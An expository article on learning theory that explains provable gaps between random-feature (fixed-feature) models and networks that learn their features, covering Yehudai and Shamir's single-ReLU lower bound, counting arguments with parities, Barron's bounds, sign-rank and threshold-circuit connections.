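# Provable gaps between random-feature models and networks that learn their features

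## Random features, learned features and leftover random weights

A random-feature model is a neural network whose hidden weights are drawn at random and frozen, so that only the last layer learns, by fitting a linear combination of the hidden units' outputs to the data. Ordinary training also adjusts the hidden weights, so the hidden units come to compute functions that depend on the task. Theorists have proved that a small network whose hidden weights are trained can easily learn some functions that no random-feature model of feasible size can match. Every trained network also starts from random weights, and some of that randomness can survive training, so these theorems might also limit what the leftover randomness can do.

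The simplest setting is the two-layer network

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i).$$

The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. Hidden unit $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$, also $d$ numbers long, and a bias $b_i$. It computes $w_i\cdot x + b_i$ and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. This unit is called a ReLU neuron (short for "rectified linear unit"), and the function of $x$ it computes is a feature. The number of units, $r$, is the width. The final layer, called the readout, multiplies each feature by a coefficient $u_i$ and adds the results to produce the output. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 500$, the hidden layer has 500,500 weights and biases, and the readout has 500 coefficients.

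### What training changes

In a random-feature model, training changes only those 500 readout weights. The features' values on the training examples form a table with one row per example and one column per feature. Minimizing squared error is ordinary least squares on that table, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. The prediction is nonlinear in $x$, because every ReLU has a kink, but it is linear in the readout weights, so the problem is convex and has no bad local minima.

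Random features are nearly as old as neural networks. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, connected each "association unit" to randomly located points on an artificial retina. A unit fired when its summed input reached a fixed threshold, and learning changed only the strength of its output. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, used random features to speed up kernel methods. A kernel method learns a linear function over a fixed, possibly infinite-dimensional feature map. It uses the map only through inner products between pairs of inputs, and working with these pairs gets slow on large datasets. Rahimi and Recht replaced the map with a modest number of random features whose inner products approximate the original ones, then ran fast linear methods on those features.

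Gradient descent on the whole network also moves the $w_i$. For the loss $\tfrac12 (f(x)-y)^2$ on one example with target value $y$, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is

$$(f(x)-y)\; u_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot x + b_i > 0]\; x,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the unit is on and zero when it is off. The factor $f(x)-y$ is how the target gets into the hidden layer. Over many steps the weight vectors turn and stretch in whatever way reduces the error, and the hidden-unit functions that result are learned features.

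Very wide networks complicate this, because gradient descent can update every hidden weight and still leave the features practically where they started. When $r$ is large each unit contributes little to the output, and a great many tiny moves together suffice to fit the training set. If all the parameters $\theta$ stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

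$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The entries of that gradient are functions of $x$ that the random initialization fixes before any data arrives. Some are the original ReLU features. Others come from the hidden weights, and equal $u_i x_j$ when unit $i$ was on at initialization and zero when it was off. Training only chooses the coefficients $\theta-\theta_0$. The inner products of these gradients between pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), whose eigenvalues determine how fast the training error shrinks.

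How far the weights move depends on scale. If $\alpha$ multiplies the network's output, Zhao bounds the total distance the weights travel by $\sqrt{2\sigma_{\max}R_0}\,/\,(\alpha\,\sigma_{\min})$, where $R_0$ is the initial training loss and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ bound the eigenvalues of the unscaled kernel during training. For a given initial loss, a larger $\alpha$ produces the same change in predictions with less weight movement, and extra width has a similar effect in the usual parameterization. The NTK uses more features than the readout alone would, because it includes the effect of small changes to the hidden weights, but Zhao still classes it as "a fixed-feature theory".

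Fixed features are any functions, random or designed, that are chosen without knowledge of the target and then combined linearly. The random-feature model and the NTK regime both use fixed features. A lower bound for fixed features therefore applies even when gradient descent updates every weight in a network, provided the weights hardly move. The conference version of Yehudai and Shamir's paper explicitly lists the linearized NTK as an example.

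In 2018 and 2019, Du, Allen-Zhu, Li and others proved that gradient descent succeeds on over-parameterized networks, which are larger than the task needs and often have far more parameters than training examples. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) shows that these proofs effectively treat the features as fixed at their random initial values. Some of the proofs write each ReLU neuron as a linear function times an on/off switch, show that few switches flip within a limited number of steps, and then substitute the initial switches for the trained ones. Others show that the trained network's output stays within a small $\epsilon$ of the output of the trained readout on top of the *initial* hidden weights. Either way, the guarantee covers only functions that a linear model over random features could already learn. The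 proofs are correct and establish that a nonconvex training problem can be tractable, but they leave out whatever networks gain by changing their features.

### Existence, samples and computation

A model can fail to learn a function because no setting of its weights approximates the function, because identifying a good setting takes too many examples, or because the search takes too long even with enough examples. People often conflate these three problems, and a separation result treats them quite differently for the two models it compares.

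Rahimi and Recht's follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, has a bound in which they come apart cleanly. The procedure draws $K$ random features and fits the readout to $m$ examples by convex optimization, keeping each readout weight below $C/K$ in size. With high probability, the error on new data then exceeds the best achievable in a certain reference class by at most a constant times

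$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

leaving aside factors for the loss function and the failure probability. The $1/\sqrt{K}$ term is approximation error: how far the best readout of $K$ random features falls short of the best function in the class. The $1/\sqrt{m}$ term is the price of finite data. Computation adds no term of its own, since the fit is convex. On three classification datasets the method needed more units than Adaboost, which picks its simple features one after another to suit the data, but it reached a given accuracy one to three orders of magnitude faster.

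A bound like this can look better than it is, because $C$ may grow quickly with the dimension $d$. The reference class consists of weighted combinations of all possible features in which no feature's weight exceeds $C$ times the probability density of drawing it. Suppose the target is a single neuron pointing in direction $w^*$. The obvious way to write it is as an average over a narrow cone of directions around $w^*$, and $C$ is then one over the probability that a random direction lands in the cone. That probability shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Another way of writing the neuron might give a smaller $C$, so this doesn't prove impossibility, but it suggests how an exponential dependence on $d$ might arise.

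A separation result proves that random-feature models fail on certain targets and that networks that learn their features succeed on the same ones. In the results that matter most here, the first part shows that, with high probability over the draw of the features, *every* choice of readout weights leaves the error above some constant unless the model is enormous. Since no good readout weights exist in that case, more data or computing time can't help. The features must be chosen before the target is known, because anyone who knew the target could use it as the only feature.

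It is usually trivial to show that a network with learned features can represent the target, since a network containing the right neuron does so exactly. The positive half of a gap proof must therefore give a training procedure that reaches small error with a width, a number of examples and a number of steps that all grow at most polynomially in $d$.

Two details are worth checking in any such pair of results. The first is whether the negative result covers models with arbitrarily large readout weights. Some theorems rule out only models whose width and readout weights are both moderate, so a narrow model with huge weights might still succeed. In the conference version of their paper, Yehudai and Shamir argue that such a model would be of little practical use, because the known guarantees for stochastic gradient descent need a number of steps that grows polynomially with the norm of the solution,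 and because exponentially large weights can overflow a computer's number format. The second detail is whether both results use the same targets. Yehudai and Shamir prove that matching even one ReLU neuron can take exponentially many random features or exponentially large readout weights. For the positive result, they rely on earlier learning guarantees. Their target neuron has a bias term, which those guarantees usually omit. They doubt that the omission matters, and they are probably right, but it means the two results don't strictly cover the same targets.

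Error in these statements means squared error averaged over Gaussian inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-y(x))^2\big],$$

where each of the $d$ coordinates of $x$ is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance one. This is the average over the whole distribution and not over a training set, so it already grants the learner unlimited data. It is an average, too, which means that a model can do badly on rare inputs without much penalty. A useful yardstick is the model that always outputs zero, whose error equals the mean square of the target. Gaussian inputs favor no direction in space, and they turn averages into geometry: for any two vectors $a$ and $b$, the average of $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$ is just $a\cdot b$.

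### A random subspace misses a fixed vector

Yehudai and Shamir begin with a case that has no ReLU in it at all. The target is the linear function $w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length one. The features are $w_1\cdot x,\dots,w_r\cdot x$, with the directions $w_i$ drawn independently from any spherically symmetric distribution. Whatever the readout weights, the model computes

$$\sum_i u_i (w_i\cdot x) = v\cdot x, \qquad v=\sum_i u_i w_i,$$

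so it is a linear function whose weight vector $v$ has to lie in the span of the random directions. Under Gaussian inputs its squared error is exactly $\|v-w^*\|^2$. The best available $v$ is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span, and the error left over is the squared length of the part of $w^*$ that sticks out at right angles.

Take $d=1{,}000$ and 500 features. The features span a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. Nothing in the draw favors $w^*$, so the odds are the same if one holds the subspace still and picks $w^*$ at random from the unit sphere instead. Turn the axes so that the subspace consists of the first 500 coordinates. The error is then the sum of the squares of the last 500 coordinates of a random unit vector. All 1,000 squares add up to one and by symmetry they have the same average, so the expected error is 1/2. (In general it is $1-r/d$.)

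In high dimensions this sum varies little. Its standard deviation here is about 0.022, so an error of 1/4 is about eleven standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of an error that low is less than one in $10^{30}$. In the plane, by contrast, a random line through the origin gets that close to a fixed unit vector a third of the time. Proposition 4.1 in the paper proves the general result for any width up to half the dimension. With probability at least $1 - e^{-cd}$, where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$, no readout brings the squared error below 1/4. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so even the best readout misses at least a quarter of the target's variance.

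This lower bound holds however large the readout weights are, but 1,000 random features are enough to span the whole space and bring the error to zero. The random-feature model then fits 1,000 readout weights, the same number that plain linear regression would fit. It uses 1,000 units where one learned unit would do and has to store a million frozen numbers, but the problem is still not hard. Linear functions of $x$ form a $d$-dimensional space, which $d$ random features span, whereas nonlinear functions form an infinite-dimensional space that no finite set of features can span. Approximating a nonlinear function can therefore require exponentially many random features.

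### The random weight residue

Let $W_0$ be the random matrix from which a layer's training starts and $W_T$ the matrix after $T$ steps. One can always write

$$W_T = \rho\, W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the accumulated change due to gradients. The factor $\rho$ equals one in plain gradient descent. Many training recipes add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, and $\rho$ is then the product of those numbers. The random weight residue is the part of $W_T$ that still equals the initial draw, shrunken or not. It need not be all of $\rho W_0$, because $\Delta W$ can cancel some of it: a weight that began at 0.3 and finished at zero has left no residue.

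Trained networks often keep some trace of their random initial weights. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) found that most weights in a trained Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) had kept their initial sign.

Looking random and being left over from initialization are different properties of trained weights. The singular values of a large random matrix follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, and *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) treats values outside the curve as signs of learned structure. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) writes a trained matrix as an independent random part plus a structured part, but describes this split as a modeling device. Both papers concern the statistics of the final matrix, whereas identifying leftover weights requires a copy of the initial weights, because the leftover part consists of the particular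 numbers drawn before training.

The leftover random weights matter to people who try to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that each do a little of the computation. Whatever the pieces miss goes into a remainder, and the method requires that removing this remainder not change the output on any input. The leftover random weights can therefore stay in the remainder if they don't affect the output, but the pieces have to account for them if they do.

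Separation theorems limit what random weights can compute efficiently, but they may not settle which of these cases holds, because they apply to units that are entirely random. In a trained network, the residue and the learned change share a unit, and the ReLU acts on their sum. Suppose that on some input the residue contributes 1 to a unit's total, the learned change contributes −2, and the bias is zero. The unit outputs 0, whereas a unit with only the residue would output 1 and a unit with only the learned change would output 0. It is an open question whether the theorems limit at all what the residue computes inside a shared unit.

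## Why no fixed set of features fits a large family of functions

The calculation with a random subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space also works for nonlinear functions, with functions in place of vectors. That calculation fixed one target and averaged over random features. Most lower bounds for fixed features instead keep the features the same and average over a large family of targets. These bounds therefore apply to any fixed features, however they were chosen.

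### Counting perpendicular functions

Define the inner product of two functions as $\langle f,g\rangle=\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)g(x)]$ and the squared size of $f$ as $\langle f,f\rangle$. The functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_M$ are orthonormal if each has squared size one and any two have inner product zero. They behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and $r$ features span at most $r$ dimensions, so if $M$ is much larger than $r$, most of these functions must stick out of the span. Precisely, if every target gets its best possible readout, the squared error averaged over the $M$ targets is at least

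$$1-\frac{r}{M}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $u_1,\dots,u_s$ be an orthonormal basis for the span of the features, with $s\le r$. The best approximation to $\varphi_i$ is its projection onto the span, which has squared size $\sum_k\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2$, and the error is one minus that. Bessel's inequality states that the components of a function along perpendicular directions have a total squared size no larger than that of the function itself, so $\sum_i\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2\le 1$ for each $k$. Averaging the captured part over the targets and swapping the sums gives

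$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{s}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2\le\frac{s}{M}\le\frac rM.$$

The projection is already the best choice of readout, so the bound holds however large the readout weights are.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives this proof for random subspaces as well, with $r$ as the expected dimension, and extends it to targets that overlap slightly. To bring the average error down to $\epsilon$ then takes

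$$r\ \ge\ \frac{M(1-\epsilon)}{1+\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2}}.$$

The correction in the denominator can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose a million targets all have inner product 0.001 with one another. The formula's lower bound on the number of features needed for an error of 1/2 drops from 500,000 to about 500. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) replaces the correction with the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the table of inner products and gives $r\ge M(1-\epsilon/\lambda)$. (The paper defines squared error with a factor of 1/2, so its formula has $2\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$.) In the example $\lambda=0.999$, and the bound is about 499,500. The overlap comes from a component that all the targets share. One extra feature can capture that component, and what remains of the targets is about as hard to fit as before. The paper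 uses this version of the bound to strengthen Yehudai and Shamir's theorem about a single ReLU neuron.

### Parities on 100 bits and on 50

Parities are one family to which the bound applies. Let each coordinate of the input be +1 or −1 independently with equal probability, and let $\chi_S(x)$ be the product of the coordinates in a set $S$. Since $x_j^2=1$, the product $\chi_S\chi_T$ is the parity of the coordinates in exactly one of the two sets. It equals 1 when $S=T$ and averages to zero otherwise, so the parities are orthonormal.

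With 100 bits there are

$$M=\binom{100}{5}=75{,}287{,}520$$

parities of exactly five coordinates. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on each. A million features, of any kind, leave an average error of at least 0.987. Cutting it to 1/2 takes at least 37,643,760 features, and cutting it to 0.1 takes about 67.8 million.

Yet six ReLU neurons can represent any one of these parities exactly. The parity of five bits depends only on their sum, which takes six values, and six neurons with staggered biases can fit any outputs at those values. The neurons' weights must select the five relevant coordinates, which gradient descent can find in some settings.

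For a fixed number $k$ of coordinates, $M$ grows roughly like $d^k/k!$, which is polynomial in $d$, although the degree can be large. An exponential bound requires either letting $k$ grow with $d$ or including every subset in the family. With 50 bits there are $2^{50}$ parities, about $1.1\times10^{15}$, and halving the average error takes $2^{49}$ features. At four bytes each, the readout weights alone would fill 2.25 petabytes. No sharper bound is possible for this family, because using $r$ of the parities as features gives an average error of exactly $1-r/M$.

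The same count limits how much a kernel method can learn from a given number of examples. After seeing $m$ examples, a kernel method outputs a linear combination of the $m$ functions $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_m)$, where $K$ is the kernel. These functions span at most $m$ dimensions, so Hsu concludes that guaranteeing an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every target takes at least $(1-\epsilon)M$ examples. The bound still applies if the learner chooses its own inputs, as long as it chooses them all before seeing any labels.

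In that setting, a different kind of learner can identify a parity on 50 bits from 50 examples. It asks for the labels of the 50 inputs that have a single −1, and each label is −1 exactly when the coordinate holding the −1 belongs to the parity. Efficient algorithms exist even when some labels are wrong. A kernel method needs $2^{49}$ examples to guarantee an error of 1/2, because it can only use the labels to pick a function from a span that it fixed beforehand.

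### Lucky targets

The bound is an average over the family, so it doesn't prove that any particular target is hard. A feature set that happens to include a given parity can fit that parity exactly. But the captured fractions add up to at most $r$, so fewer than $2r$ targets can have an error below 1/2. With a million features, that is at most 2.7% of the five-coordinate parities on 100 bits.

For random features, symmetry can turn the bound on the average error into a bound for one specific function. Hsu used this idea in an earlier paper with Sanford, Servedio and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021). Suppose a random-feature model draws every hidden weight independently from the same distribution. Shuffling the input coordinates doesn't change the distribution of the features, but it can turn the parity of the first five coordinates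 into the parity of any other five, so all 75 million parities have the same expected error. With a million random features, the parity of the first five coordinates therefore has an expected error of at least 0.987, and the chance that a draw brings its error below 1/2 is at most 2.7%. The paper applies the argument to smooth functions on a cube, and its bound for an explicit function is slightly weaker than its bound for the family.

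### Barron's fixed and adaptive bases

Barron (1993) already used this argument in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* to compare fixed features with units whose inner weights can adapt to the target. His units are sigmoidal, meaning that each computes a function of $a\cdot x+b$ that goes from 0 to 1, often as a smooth step. He describes his targets, which are functions on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, as mixtures of waves. The class contains the functions for which the sum of each wave's amplitude times its frequency is at most $C$, so a large $C$ permits strong, fast oscillations.

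For every target in the class, some network with $r$ adaptive units has squared error at most

$$\frac{(2C)^2}{r}.$$

For every choice of $r$ fixed features, by contrast, some target in the class has squared error at least

$$\kappa^2\,\frac{C^2}{d^2}\;r^{-2/d},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on nothing else. (Barron states this as a distance, without the square, so his exponent is $-1/d$.) Halving the adaptive bound takes twice as many units in any dimension. Halving the fixed-feature bound takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many features, which is 1,024 times as many for $d=20$ and $2^{50}$ times as many for $d=100$.

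The lower bound comes from $2r$ perpendicular cosine waves. By the counting argument with $M=2r$, any $r$ features fail to capture at least half the squared size of one of these waves. Faster waves need smaller amplitudes to stay in the class, so Barron uses the $2r$ slowest. A high-dimensional cube has many slow waves, so the fastest of the $2r$ has a frequency of only about $d\,r^{1/d}$. Its amplitude can therefore be about $C/(d\,r^{1/d})$, which explains the unusual exponent in the bound.

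This comparison is weaker than it looks. Barron only guarantees that $\kappa$ is at least about 0.005, so for moderate $C$ the lower bound shows that the error shrinks slowly, not that it is large. The parity bound is far stronger in this respect. The upper bound only proves that a good network exists, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds one in polynomial time. $C$ can also grow exponentially with the dimension.

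His proof of the upper bound nevertheless samples the hidden weights at random, from a distribution that depends on the target function. So random weights can do very well if their distribution contains information about the function.

The Kolmogorov width of a class of functions is the worst-case distance from the class to the best $r$-dimensional subspace. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (2021) improves the lower bounds on this width for classes built from shallow-network units. Counting dimensions gives no bound for an infinitely wide model, but *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that infinitely wide random-feature models with bounded norm still approximate much worse than two-layer networks in high dimension.

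### Getting every sign right

In classification, the targets are +1 or −1, and a model only needs to get the sign right. *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) studies how many fixed features a whole class of such functions requires. The same map from inputs to lists of $r$ features must serve the whole class, and each function must have a readout of those features whose sign is correct on every input. The smallest $r$ that works is the dimension complexity of the class, also known as its sign-rank.

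The number of fixed features needed to represent every function in a class is provably large for most classes, even among those that are easy to learn directly. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, and a small VC dimension means that a modest number of examples suffices for learning. Consider classes of $N$ functions on $N$ inputs. Giving each input its own feature always works, but it takes $N$ features. For VC dimension below 20, all but a vanishing fraction of classes need a number of features that grows faster than $N^{0.89}$. The proof is by counting. When the number of features $r$ is too small, $N$ points and $N$ half-spaces in $r$ dimensions can produce far fewer tables of labels than there are tables with small VC dimension. The result still holds if each readout may misclassify a small fraction of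 inputs that shrinks as $N$ grows.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that a typical class in this sense may have little to do with anything people want to learn. For example, functions that check whether certain bits have certain values need only about as many features as there are bits.

Kamath and colleagues argue that requiring the right sign on every input is too strict for judging random-feature models, which can draw their features at random and make occasional mistakes. Their probabilistic dimension complexity allows both, up to an average error $\epsilon$. It also comes in a distributional version, in which whoever designs the features knows the distribution of inputs. The definitions differ mainly in the order of the choices:

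| Measure | Order of the choices | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension complexity | features, then target, then readout | correct sign on every input |
| Probabilistic dimension complexity | recipe for random features, then input distribution and target, then a draw of features, then readout | average error at most $\epsilon$ |
| Distributional version | input distribution, then recipe for random features, then target, then a draw of features, then readout | average error at most $\epsilon$ |

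In every row, the features are chosen before the target and the readout after it. The distributional version is the easiest to satisfy because the recipe for the features can be tailored to the inputs. A lower bound for this version is therefore the strongest, and the counting argument gives one for squared error.

### Tolerating errors can save exponentially many features

Theorem 6 in *Approximate is Good Enough* shows that the exact and probabilistic measures can differ greatly. For inputs of $d$ bits, there is a class of $2^d$ functions whose dimension complexity is at least $2^{c\,d^{1/4}}$ for some positive constant $c$. If a classification error of $\epsilon$ is allowed, for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, the same class needs at most a constant times $d^4/\epsilon$ random features. The same method of drawing the features works for every distribution of inputs.

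Each function in the class takes a $d$-bit input $x$, divided into $k$ blocks of $p=k^{1/3}+\log k$ bits each, and has its own reference string $h$, divided the same way. The function outputs −1 if the last block in which $x$ and $h$ agree is odd-numbered, and +1 otherwise.

A hashing scheme shows why randomness helps, though Kamath and colleagues take a more general route through circuits. The scheme gives each block $B$ buckets and assigns every possible content of the block to a random bucket. Each block and bucket has one feature, equal to one if that block of $x$ falls in that bucket and zero otherwise, and there is also one constant feature. For the function with reference string $h$, the readout puts a weight of size $2^i$ on the bucket that holds block $i$ of $h$, with a minus sign if $i$ is odd, and a weight of 1 on the constant feature. If $x$ and $h$ agree in a block, they always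 land in the same bucket, but if they disagree, they still collide with probability $1/B$. With $B=k/\epsilon$, all $k$ comparisons are correct with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and the last match then determines the sign because the weights double from block to block.

This uses about $k^2/\epsilon$ features. To avoid collisions, the scheme would need a bucket for every possible content, or $k\cdot2^p$ features. With 8,000 blocks of 33 bits, that is about $7\times10^{13}$ features for exact answers, compared with 640 million for an error of 0.1. The theorem's lower bound, which comes from work by Chattopadhyay and Mande, shows that no exact scheme can avoid exponential growth.

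The savings come with large readout weights, the largest of which is $2^{8000}$ here. Kamath and colleagues likewise note that their construction uses extremely large features and weights. They leave open whether a comparable gap exists under squared error when the features must work for every input distribution.

If the input distribution is known in advance, the gap can be even wider, and the weights can stay moderate. Some classes then need only $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ features regardless of input length, while exact answers need $2^{\Omega(d)}$. The features are a few functions from the class, chosen so that every other function in it agrees with one of them on all but an $\epsilon$ fraction of inputs. This second gap also holds for squared error. It doesn't contradict the bound for parities, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no parity can approximate another.

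A lower bound on exact dimension complexity therefore says rather little about a random-feature model that may make a few mistakes.

### Squared error and classification error

The counting argument depends on projections, which minimize squared error, but a model can classify every input correctly and still have a large squared error. Suppose a model's output always has the correct sign, but its magnitude is 1,000 on 1% of the inputs and 1 on the rest. No rescaling brings its squared error against the ±1 labels below about 0.988, while always outputting zero gives an error of 1. The hashing scheme's outputs are similarly uneven because its weights double from block to block.

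Parities show that this difference can matter a great deal. For all parities on $d$ bits, a squared error of $\epsilon$ takes at least $(1-\epsilon)2^d$ features. Getting every sign right takes at least $2^{d/2}$, by a theorem of Forster. But Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, proved that

$$d^{\,O(\sqrt d\,\log(1/\epsilon))}$$

fixed features suffice for a classification error of $\epsilon$ under any input distribution. This is still more than any polynomial, but for large $d$ it is a vanishing fraction of $2^d$. So the exponential bound for squared error simply fails for classification.

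The number of features that parities need for classification is still unknown. Kamath and colleagues proved that even the $d$ functions that each copy one input bit need a number of random features proportional to $d$, for any fixed error below 1/2. Copying a bit is a parity of one coordinate, so the bound also applies to parities. It is far from exponential and grows no faster than the time needed to read the input.

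Proving much more would settle an old question about circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. A depth-2 threshold circuit feeds one layer of such gates into a final gate, so it is a two-layer network with steps instead of ReLUs and a yes-or-no output. Suppose that a circuit with $s$ gates takes both a description of a function $h$ and an input $x$, and computes $h(x)$. Alman and Williams showed how to convert it into

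$$O\!\left(\frac{s^2\log^2(|H|\,|X|)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

random features with classification error $\epsilon$, where $|H|$ is the number of functions in the class and $|X|$ the number of inputs. The upper half of Theorem 6 follows directly: a circuit with $O(d)$ gates computes that class, and the logarithm is proportional to $d$.

The conversion also works in reverse. A proof that parities need more than polynomially many random features for classification at some constant error would imply that no polynomial-size depth-2 threshold circuit can compute the parity of a chosen set of bits, a function known as inner product mod 2. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), exponential lower bounds for this function exist when the weights in one of the two layers are integers of polynomial size. With unrestricted weights, nobody has proved a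 super-polynomial lower bound for any explicit function.

Progress on the unrestricted case has been slow. Kane and Williams proved in 2016 that an explicit function of $n$ bits needs about $n^{1.5}$ gates. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised this to nearly $n^{2.5}$ in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, but for a much harder function, one computable in exponential time given an oracle that answers NP problems. Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* that a function of the same kind needs a nearly cubic number of wires, the connections between gates.

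Hard classes for classification exist. Bindua and colleagues note that a random $N\times N$ table of signs needs on the order of $N/\log^2N$ fixed features with high probability, even with errors allowed. But it is difficult to prove such a bound for an explicitly defined class. This probably explains why work on the advantage of neural networks over kernels has concentrated on squared error, as Kamath and colleagues suggest.

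Limiting the size of the readout weights makes it easier to prove that a fixed set of features fails. Balcan, Blum and Srebro proved such a result in 2008 for the hinge loss, a standard training loss for classifiers that penalizes any output whose sign is wrong or whose magnitude is too small. If each input's feature vector has norm at most one, then fitting all parities on $d$ bits with a small hinge loss requires readout weights whose norm grows like $2^{d/2}$, however many features there are.

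## The single ReLU neuron that random features cannot cheaply match

A single ReLU neuron is a more practical learning target than a parity, since most networks consist of ReLU neurons. Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound for a single ReLU neuron covers certain steep neurons that the random features must match very closely.

### The two theorems

The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a single neuron with a long weight vector:

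$$y(x)=\max(0,\;w^*\cdot x+b^*),\qquad \|w^*\|=d^3,\qquad |b^*|\le 6d^4+1.$$

For $d=100$ the weight vector has length one million, and the bias can be as large as 600 million. Suppose that $r$ random features $f_i$ with readout weights $u_i$ achieve a squared error of at most 1/50:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^r u_i f_i(x)-y(x)\Big)^2\Big]\le\frac1{50}.$$

Then, with high probability over the draw of the features,

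$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\;\ge\;\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$. The result needs $d$ to be large enough, and it needs features whose root-mean-square size is at most exponential in $d$.

Theorem 4.1, one of two versions of the bound, covers features of the form $f_i(Wx)$, where the rows of $W$ are random unit vectors and the $f_i$ are any functions. An ordinary layer of random ReLUs has this form, and so does a deep random network whose first layer multiplies the input by $W$. For these features, there is a bias $b^*$ such that, for every neuron weight vector $w^*$ of length $d^3$, the bound holds for nearly every draw of $W$.

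Theorem 4.2 drops the requirement of a random linear map and allows features from any distribution, so it also covers kernel methods and the NTK features. However, it only guarantees that *some* $w^*$ of length $d^3$ is hard, and which one may depend on the distribution. No single $w^*$ can be hard for every distribution, because the features could include that very neuron.

The paper gives no value for $c$, so we can't say at what dimension the bound starts to matter. If $c$ were 0.1, the right-hand side would stay below one until $d$ reached about 280.

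### Hiding a wave in a sum of neurons

The proof starts from a function that is much harder than a neuron. Let $a=6d^2+1$ and

$$\psi(z)=\max(0,z+a)+2\sum_{n=1}^{a}(-1)^n\max(0,\,z+a-2n)-1.$$

At $z=-a$ the first ReLU switches on and $\psi$ starts to climb with slope 1. Two units later the next ReLU switches on with coefficient −2 and changes the slope to −1. The slope keeps reversing every two units, so $\psi$ zigzags between −1 and 1 from $-a$ to $a$, repeating every four units.

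Substituting $z=w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of length $d$, gives a wave $\psi_w(x)=\psi(w\cdot x)$ on the input space. It is made of $6d^2+2$ neurons that all have direction $w$ and differ only in their biases. For $d=100$, that is 60,002 neurons. The standard deviation of $w\cdot x$ is then 100, so 50 full periods fit within one standard deviation of the mean.

Waves in different directions are almost perpendicular as functions. The zigzag is close to a sine wave, since the sine with the same period accounts for 98.6% of its mean square, and for sines the inner product has a simple formula under Gaussian inputs:

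$$\mathbb{E}_x[\sin(p\cdot x)\sin(q\cdot x)]=\tfrac12\Big(e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2}-e^{-\|p+q\|^2/2}\Big).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are $\pi/2$ times the two weight vectors, so each has length 157 when $d=100$. If the directions are only ten degrees apart, $\|p-q\|$ is about 27 and the inner product is about $10^{-163}$. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

It follows, by the same reasoning as in the counting argument for parities, that no fixed function can have a sizable component along many of these waves. Yehudai and Shamir show that for any function $f$,

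$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\langle f,\psi_w\rangle^2\big]\le 20\,\|f\|^2e^{-c_1d},$$

where the average is over random directions $w$, $\|f\|^2$ is the mean square of $f$, and $c_1$ is another positive constant. So each random feature is almost uncorrelated with a typical wave, and a combination of features can only fit the wave by adding up these minute correlations. For a model $g=\sum_i \tilde u_if_i$,

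$$\|g-\psi_w\|^2\;\ge\;\|\psi_w\|^2-2|\langle g,\psi_w\rangle|\;\ge\;\frac16-2\,r\max_i|\tilde u_i|\,e^{-cd}.$$

The wave's mean square is about 1/3, but 1/6 is enough for the proof. The error stays close to 1/6 or above unless $r\max_i|\tilde u_i|$ is exponentially large.

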